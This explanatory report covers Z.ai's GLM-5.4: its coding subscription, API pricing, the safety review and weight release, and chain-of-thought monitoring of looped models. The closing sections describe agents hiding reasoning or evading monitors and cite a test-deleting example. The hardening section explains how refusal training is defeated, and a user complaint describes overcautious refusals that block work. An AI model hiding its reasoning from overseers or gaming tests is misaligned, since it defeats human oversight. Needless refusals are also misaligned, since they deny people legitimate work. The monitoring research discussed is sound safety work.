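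Z.ai already had more demand than it could serve. From 23 January, it sold only a limited number of plans each day, released at 10:00, as 天天时讯广角's *2026国内AI编程订阅横评* (2026) reports. In April, it stopped automatically renewing its oldest plans, which had no weekly limit, according to 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026).

The plans that followed counted prompts instead of tokens. Pro allowed about 400 prompts per five hours and 2,000 per week, and Z.ai estimated that each prompt would call the model 15 to 20 times. At peak hours, GLM-5.2 used up the quota three times as fast. Such a quota is hard to plan around because a prompt can ask for anything from correcting a typo to rewriting half a program.

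Z.ai introduced credits on 30 July and said in its *Plan Update Announcement* (2026) that they would make usage transparent. They do, but Chinese prices also rose, with Pro going up to 3.6 times its earlier price. Lite still cost $18 outside China in October, so the increase brought Chinese prices roughly into line with those abroad.

In September, Z.ai also began selling the plan on Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace.

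### Why Z.ai sells a quota for other companies' tools

The plan works in more than 20 coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose makers sell competing models. These tools run separately from the model and send requests to whichever model service the user has set. Z.ai accepts requests in the format that Claude Code uses, so a developer can switch to GLM by changing an address and a key.

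Z.ai can therefore win customers without persuading them to learn a new tool. It has marketed the plan against Anthropic's. *Z.ai Launches GLM Coding Plan*, Barchart's copy of the company's announcement, said the Max tier offered three times the usage of the comparable Claude Max plan.

Subscriptions also bring in regular income, and many subscribers won't use their whole quota. The analysts Ma cites compare the plan to a mobile phone contract. The half-price hours also shift work to times when Z.ai's scarce chips would otherwise be less busy.

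Z.ai lets subscribers use the quota only in supported tools. Otherwise, a company could build its own product on discounted tokens instead of paying API prices. Enforcement seems to have been loose, at least on release day. Willison bought a subscription to try GLM-5.4 and found that the subscription key also worked with a command-line plugin he had just written.

Customers who switch to GLM by changing an address can leave just as easily. ZCode, Z.ai's free desktop coding agent, ties users more closely to the company because it requires a Z.ai account and is built mainly around GLM models. ZCode is still fairly small. *ZCode* (2026), a profile on the tracking site Amplifying, counts 2,119 proposed code changes on public GitHub that are labelled as coming from ZCode. That figure is a minimum because it excludes private projects and unlabelled work.

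### The rollout

GLM-5.4 appeared in the plan's model menu on Monday, 23 November. TechNode reported it that afternoon, Beijing time, before Z.ai had published a full technical introduction. By evening, Z.ai had announced that all subscribers could use the model, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). ZCode and Z.ai's chat service added it the same day, as did Trae, WorkBuddy and Qoder, three coding tools from other companies.

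Subscribers select the model by entering the name "glm-5.4". In Claude Code, "glm-5.4[1m]" selects the million-token window.

Z.ai also gave subscribers on "V2", "V3" and team plans 50% more quota for GLM-5.4. V2 is the prompt-based plan that Z.ai stopped selling to new customers in July, and V3 is presumably the credit-based one. V1, evidently the oldest plan, has no weekly limit and did not get the increase.

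The API opened on 2 December, after a security assessment. IT之家 reported that Z.ai set the same price as for the previous model. Mistral began serving GLM-5.4 the same day from data centres in the European Union, and promises not to retain customers' data. European companies can therefore use the model without sending their code to Z.ai.

### API prices

Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens, $0.26 per million cached input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.4. Its price list, *Pricing*, already listed the same prices for GLM-5.1, and lower ones for GLM-5 ($1.00, $0.20 and $3.20). The flagship's price per token has therefore stayed the same since the spring, although GLM-5.4's second pass adds about a third to the computation in short contexts. Z.ai must have saved elsewhere or accepted a lower margin.

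Suppose an agent sends 20 million input tokens over a long task, 90% of them cached, and writes 500,000 tokens. That is about as much output as GLM-5.4 needed for Leiphone's trading game. At Z.ai's prices, the run costs

2 × $1.40 + 18 × $0.26 + 0.5 × $4.40 = $9.68

Cached input accounts for almost half of this, even though it has the lowest price per token. Without caching, the run would cost $30.20.

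By 3 December, *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* listed seven hosts, including Z.ai but not Mistral. The last column gives the cost of the example run at each host.

| Host | Input ($) | Cached input ($) | Output ($) | Example run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | 1.20 | 0.10 | 4.00 | 6.20 |
| Mistral, Baseten | 1.40 | 0.14 | 4.40 | 7.52 |
| Z.ai, Crusoe, Friendli, Inferact, Modal | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 | 9.68 |

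The example run costs 22% less on Mistral and Baseten than on Z.ai, although their input and output prices are no lower. The tracker also listed an uptime of 88% for Z.ai's service, compared with at least 99% for the other six. These figures date from less than a day after the API opened, so they may only reflect a rush of new users.

Prices may fall further. *GLM 5.3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 42 hosts for GLM-5.3 in early October, less than two months after its release. The host with the lowest input price charged $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.04 per million cached input tokens, but still charged $4.40 per million output tokens. The example run would have cost $3.02 there, less than a third of Z.ai's price.

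The number of tokens GLM-5.4 writes can offset its low price per token. For Leiphone's trading game, it wrote about 20 times as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra, and this output would have cost about $2.27 through the API. Astra's output would have cost the same at $87 per million tokens, 20 times Z.ai's price. GLM-5.4 also made almost five times as many requests, which would add to its input costs.

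### Why long runs cost disproportionately more

An agent's bill grows faster than the number of requests because each request sends the accumulated history again. If every request adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the first sends 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the two-hundredth 200,000. After *n* requests, the total input is

1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 ≈ 500*n*² tokens

For 200 requests this comes to about 20 million tokens, as in the example. Two hundred requests is realistic for GLM-5.4, which made nearly that many for the trading game and for the average KingBench 4 task. The next table extends the example to longer runs, assuming 2,500 output tokens per request and 90% of the input cached.

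| Requests | Input (million tokens) | Output (million tokens) | Cost through Z.ai's API | Credits at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.5 | $9.68 | 5,640 |
| 400 | 80 | 1.0 | $34.32 | 20,160 |
| 600 | 180 | 1.5 | $73.92 | 43,560 |

Three times as many requests cost 7.6 times as much. The history reaches 600,000 tokens by the end of the longest run, which the million-token window can hold. A smaller window would have forced the tool to shorten the history earlier. Users can save a lot by starting a new session for each task or having the tool summarise old steps.

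### Subscription or API

The credits in the table are based on GLM-5.3's credit rates, which probably also apply to GLM-5.4 because the two models have the same API prices. With the extra 50%, Pro's 60,000 weekly credits are worth 90,000, enough for 16 of the 200-request runs per week at the full rate, or 69 per month.

| | Lite | Pro | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $18 | About $79 | About $159 |
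| 200-request runs per month, all at peak hours | 12 | 69 | 161 |
| 200-request runs per month, all off-peak | 23 | 138 | 323 |
| Runs for the same money through Z.ai's API | 1.9 | 8.2 | 16.4 |

The subscription is therefore much cheaper for regular users. Pro pays for itself with the ninth run of the month. API customers, however, can build the model into their own products, choose another host and work without a weekly limit.

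The Lite plan is less convenient than its monthly total suggests. One run at peak hours takes 5,640 credits, but Lite's five-hour quota is 2,000, or 3,000 if the extra 50% applies to it too. The agent would have to stop partway and wait for new credits. Off-peak, the run takes 2,820 credits and would just fit within the larger quota.

Z.ai says subscribers can save up to 92% compared with API prices for GLM-5.3. The arithmetic supports this for a Max subscriber who works only off-peak and uses every credit. Z.ai probably loses money on such a customer, who pays about eight cents per dollar of use at list prices, because its gross margin across all its business was only 26% in the first half of 2026. The plan therefore depends on other subscribers using much less than they pay for.

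Z.ai valued the monthly quota of the earlier prompt-based plans at 15 to 30 times the subscription fee at API prices. For the example run, the credit-based plans provide usage worth about 4 to 13 times the fee with GLM-5.3 and 6 to 20 times with GLM-5.4. The larger quota for GLM-5.4 thus makes up for part of what subscribers lost in July.

Some subscribers were already running out of quota before GLM-5.4 arrived. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) collects complaints from users of several coding subscriptions, including a Z.ai Max subscriber who had used half the weekly quota after a billion tokens. That implies about 2 billion tokens per week, more than Z.ai's estimates for GLM-5.3 at the same tier, which reach at most 1.46 billion even off-peak and at a 98% cache hit rate. The subscriber may have been on an older plan or using a cheaper model. Complaints about GitHub Copilot and Cursor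 were similar, so the problem isn't specific to Z.ai.

GLM-5.4 may use up quotas faster, despite the extra 50%. If it needs twice as many tokens as GLM-5.3 for the same task, subscribers will finish a quarter fewer tasks per week than before. They can make their quota last longer by using GLM-5.3-Flash for easier work, since it uses about a third as many credits per token as GLM-5.3.

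## Safety checks, the release of the weights, and reasoning that is not written down

Z.ai can cut off a subscriber or API customer who misuses a model, but cannot recall weights that someone has already downloaded. With both GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4, it offered hosted access first and held the weights back for further safety work.

### GLM-5.3's hacking ability

GLM-5.3 became available to users on 14 August 2026. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety evaluation and hardening, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai did this because of the model's skill at attacking software, which, in the words of the model card *GLM-5.3*, "developed faster than we expected" as Z.ai scaled up post-training.

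This is a plausible side effect of training a model to code, because finding a security flaw takes much the same steps as fixing a bug. In both cases, the model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program can go wrong and run something to confirm it.

On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored less than one point higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The three models are effectively tied, since the standard error on a single run of 1,507 tasks is about 0.9 points. On the harder problem of turning a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results but stayed well behind both American models. On ExploitGym, it completed 15% of the tasks within six hours, compared with 4.5% for GLM-5.2 and 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

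ExploitGym's time limit flatters fast models. Z.ai calculated it from each model's usual output speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much in the same time. That may be part of the reason it completed 105 tasks in two hours and Kimi K3 only 36. (An attacker would benefit from the speed too, so the comparison isn't meaningless.)

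Z.ai used the two weeks for an evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter and require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacks. IT之家 reported that Z.ai announced the release of the weights on the evening of 28 August. Noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the date as 25 August, perhaps because the files appeared online before the announcement.

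### A licence with one added condition

GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 are under the permissive MIT licence. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's licence as having "no regional limits", according to the model card quoted by SemiAnalysis.

GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which also permits local use, fine-tuning and commercial products. However, organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must go through a security review before they offer the model to others as a service, as Z.ai's 李子玄 (Li Zixuan) explained in IT之家's report. Noze describes the rest of the text as close to the MIT licence.

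The condition gives only narrow protection against attackers. It applies to the largest cloud companies, which could bring the model to the most users but can also monitor and block them. It does not apply to smaller hosts or to anyone who runs the model privately, as a criminal group would.

The condition may matter more commercially, because it gives Z.ai some influence over how the largest companies sell its model. 第一财经 reported that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock added GLM-5.3 in October and shares revenue with Z.ai based on usage. Whether the licence helped Z.ai get those terms is unknown.

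The smaller *GLM-5.3-Flash*, released in the same week as the GLM-5.3 weights, codes almost as well but has the ordinary MIT licence. If hacking ability comes from coding ability, safety alone does not easily explain why only the larger model has the extra condition.

### What Z.ai checked in GLM-5.4

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, it said it would open the API after a security assessment and planned to release the weights responsibly. The API opened nine days later. IT之家's report on the opening covers the price and the new architecture but gives no results from the assessment.

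It is unclear what the assessment covered. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so Z.ai may have tested the model's ability to attack software, the model's answers to harmful requests, the protection of the company's own servers, or all of these. The company may also have been completing checks that Chinese rules require.

Every subscriber already had the model and, as Willison found, could also reach it from outside the supported tools, so the assessment did not decide who could use it. The delay still limited how many people used the model and how much they used it while Z.ai was testing, and the company could have withdrawn the model if something had gone wrong.

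Z.ai published less about GLM-5.4 than it had about GLM-5.3. The GLM-5.3 card lists scores on three security benchmarks, along with the time limits, the number of runs and the steps to prevent cheating. It does not explain how the two-week evaluation worked, what the hardening changed or what result would have stopped the release. When GLM-5.4 launched, outsiders lacked even a rough measure of its hacking ability.

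That ability is probably at least close to GLM-5.3's, because Z.ai could reuse the training tasks that had produced it. But Z.ai may also have used GLM-5.4's separate post-training to make the model refuse more.

### Whether anyone can download GLM-5.4

The weights were not public at the launch. Europa Press' *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026) put "closed weights" in its headline the next day. By 3 December, the price tracker ModelIndex listed the model as open-weight on its page *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed*, with a link to a GLM-5.4 repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

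The same listing provides some support for this. The six outside hosts it shows were available more of the time than Z.ai's own service. If they were only forwarding requests to Z.ai, they would have failed whenever it did. One of them, Inferact, also lists a different number format from Z.ai's. At least some of the hosts therefore very likely run their own copies of the weights, as Mistral does in its European data centres.

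This still doesn't prove a public release, because Z.ai could have given the weights to selected hosts under contract. Mistral began serving the model on the day the API opened, and preparing a 750-billion-parameter model with a new architecture takes time, so Mistral probably had the weights before that day. The tracker's label is not strong evidence either, since the same page is almost certainly wrong about the model's maximum output.

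Chinese coverage from the same days leaves it unclear whether the weights had been released. 赵's *智谱GLM-5.4上线国家超算互联网* (2026) reports that China's national supercomputing platform began offering GLM-5.4 on 3 December, but only through an API, and does not mention downloadable weights. A release by then would also have been quicker than GLM-5.3's, which took two weeks.

The weights may well be public, but as of 3 December the only evidence is one automated listing. Their release date is also uncertain, because the tracker's date of 2 December is that of the API. Its licence field contains only "Open weights", without naming a licence. GLM-5.3's licence seems most likely, since it is the most recent one used for a flagship and GLM-5.4 raises the same concerns. A company that wants to host or modify the model should wait for the licence text, because the MIT licence and GLM-5.3's have different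 terms for large hosts.

### What hardening can change

Hardening usually means training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer collects such requests, has testers rephrase them until the model complies, and trains it to refuse those versions too. A company that hosts a model can also filter requests and answers, look for suspicious patterns across an account, and close the account, but these protections are not included when the weights are released.

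Refusal training makes the model more likely to refuse, but it does not remove the model's ability to find flaws. Anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply, which takes far less data and computation than teaching it to find flaws did. Refusal training therefore mainly stops people who use the model unmodified. It will delay a capable group but is unlikely to stop one.

Leaving dangerous material out of training lasts longer, because anyone who wants the skill must then teach it to the model. Such material would be difficult to leave out of the GLM models' training, because GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew along with its coding ability, and coding is the main thing Z.ai sells.

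The model's size is a practical obstacle to retraining it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* puts the minimum memory for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes. That is about 2.3 bits for each of its 753 billion parameters, so the figure must be for a heavily compressed version. Retraining the full model takes several times as much memory. When the model card showed 410,000 downloads in a month, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and only three fine-tuned ones. Few people seem to retrain it, although attackers would be unlikely to publish their versions and could rent the hardware.

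Hardening can also hinder ordinary users. In *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, posted on Hugging Face, GrizzlyBear5678 complained that the released GLM-5.3 was so cautious that it sometimes prevented any work. This is one anonymous complaint, but it illustrates how hardening an open model can obstruct honest users who leave it unchanged, even though attackers have a reason to train the refusals away.

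### The case for and against releasing the weights

Defenders need to analyse attacks too, and closed models sometimes refuse to help them. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to 北京日报's *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026), the company first gave the attack logs to commercial closed models, which refused to analyse them, and then used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the sensitive data stayed inside the company.

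This is a good argument for open weights, though both companies have an interest in making it. The argument is weaker for hardened weights, because Hugging Face used the model from before Z.ai's August hardening, and a model trained to refuse anything that looks like an attack might have refused to process the same logs.

Z.ai also announced "Open Source Shield" (开源的盾) alongside GLM-5.3, promising continuous security audits of important open-source projects and free model use for their maintainers. This could help considerably if maintainers fix flaws before attackers find them. But small projects often have few volunteers, and a model can report flaws faster than they can check and repair them.

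The argument against releasing the weights is that release is permanent. A developer can block a new kind of misuse on a hosted model the same day, but can't change copies that people have already downloaded. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the state of the art. OpenAI competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers share this view, but hosted models are still easier to control than downloaded ones.

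The danger a release adds depends on what attackers can already get. Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, scored only 4.5 points below GLM-5.3 at finding flaws, so GLM-5.3 added little there. GLM-5.3 was much further ahead at exploiting flaws, which is where an open release matters most.

A delay before the release may be more useful than the hardening, because it gives defenders time to use the model first. Two weeks is enough to scan a lot of software, but probably not enough for users to install all the resulting fixes. Z.ai has not described any such head start for GLM-5.4.

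### Why written reasoning helps oversight

Looping raises a separate safety question about how much of a model's reasoning people can see. A chain of thought can reveal a harmful or dishonest plan before the model acts on it. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads the text and flags suspicious passages, such as a coding agent's plan to delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before it produces a token, so on hard enough tasks it has to write down intermediate results. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Neither reason guarantees that the text is complete or true, and the paper presents monitoring as an addition to other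 safeguards.

The paper calls the opportunity to monitor written reasoning fragile. Reinforcement learning may push the reasoning away from readable language, and developers may train it to look harmless. A new architecture may also let a model do more of its reasoning without text. The paper therefore recommends that developers consider the effect on monitoring when they choose an architecture.

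*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a way to calculate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain that never passes through readable text. The paper argues for models with high serial depth and low opaque serial depth, which can reason at length but have to do it in writing. It also provides an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on opaque serial depth for a given network, though a trained model may use far less.

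### From 78 layer runs to 106

Counting layer runs gives a rough version of this measure for the GLM models. Later tokens can read the hidden results of earlier ones through the key-value cache, but each layer reads only its own entries. Layer 40, for example, reads only the keys and values that layer 40 computed for earlier tokens, so information in the cache can move up the stack but never back down. Information returns to the first layer only through a written token. In GLM-5, an unwritten chain can therefore be at most 78 layer runs long, however long the text is.

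In GLM-5.4, the limit is 106 layer runs. As far as the published design shows, the second pass of one token does not feed into the first pass of a later token, so the chain cannot grow from one token to the next. The last column shows how many tokens a model must produce to complete a chain of 1,000 layer runs.

| Model | Layer runs per token | Tokens for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 92 | 11 |
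| GLM-5 to GLM-5.3 | 78 | 13 |
| GLM-5.4 | 106 | 10 |
| GLM-5.4, if it made three passes | 134 | 8 |
| Huginn at 32 passes | 132 | 8 |

GLM-5.4's limit is only 15% higher than that of GLM-4.5, which has no loop at all.

Even a modest increase can matter for a particular task. If finding a software flaw means following a chain of twenty causes and effects, as Z.ai told investors, and each link took four layer runs, the chain would need 80 runs. That is slightly too many for GLM-5.3 to complete without writing anything down, but well within GLM-5.4's limit. The figure of four runs per link is invented, and some layers are used to read the input or prepare the output. Still, Z.ai wants the loop to help with the kind of reasoning that would be most useful for a security monitor to read.

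If Z.ai is right that the looped 30-billion-parameter model wrote shorter answers because some reasoning had moved into the second pass, a monitor has less of the model's reasoning to read.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues more generally that a model that can do little reasoning without writing it down has to put a harmful plan into its chain of thought if the plan needs many consecutive steps. A model that does more unwritten reasoning is also likely to learn ways of thinking that are less like a human's, such as following several lines of thought at once, which would make its internal computation harder to interpret too. According to the paper, these problems will probably be much worse in models with a large capacity for unwritten reasoning than in current models that write out their thoughts.

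Its main definition also covers slow loops, such as a long-term memory that a model carries from one task to the next in a form people cannot read. GLM-5.4's published design includes nothing like that.

The best reply to the worry about hidden reasoning is that GLM-5.4 still has to write a lot. A task as long as Leiphone's trading game cannot fit into 106 layer runs, and a coding agent's commands, file changes and test results appear in its log. The loop also reuses one selection of earlier tokens, which further limits hidden reasoning because the model has to write new tokens to carry out a long search through a codebase.

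### Monitoring tests on looped models

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested how well monitors work on looped models. It ran the 1.4-billion and 2.6-billion-parameter versions of Ouro with four, six and eight loops each. In several tasks, the prompt contained a cue that could influence the model, and the monitor had to detect from the output whether it did. In some tests, the model was instructed to conceal its behaviour or evade a monitor.

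When monitors read only the chain of thought, more loops made detection harder on one group of logic, science and engineering tasks, and only when the model was trying to hide something. Results on the other five tasks were fairly stable. This is mildly reassuring for GLM-5.4, whose loop is much smaller, but the affected tasks, which are technical problems under pressure, resemble a coding agent's work.

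Monitors that saw only the model's actions did much worse overall, so a log of actions is a weak substitute for a readable chain of thought. On one judgement task, their score for the smaller Ouro model fell from 93% at four loops to 32% at eight. It is hard to attribute this drop to the extra loops alone, because the score for the larger model rose from 96% to 99%. Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, so the smaller model may have been behaving erratically at eight.

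Ouro is much smaller than GLM-5.4 and loops its whole stack, so these scores do not carry over directly, but they are some reason to monitor the number of loops. If Z.ai lets harder tokens make more passes, as it plans, the limit on unwritten reasoning will rise most where the reasoning is hardest. A fixed maximum number of passes would cap this increase, and Z.ai could publish that number with the model.

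Looping may also give researchers a new signal to study, the gate values. A high gate value in GLM-5.4's first pass means that the pass changed the token's hidden state a lot. With the weights, researchers could check whether such tokens coincide with steps missing from the chain of thought. The gate values would only show where to look, not what the model had computed there.

Z.ai could run a more direct test with the looped and unlooped 30-billion-parameter models it already has. It could give both models the same tasks with hidden cues, have the same monitor read their reasoning, and compare how often the monitor detects the cues' influence. The result would be most useful before the company trains a model with a third pass.
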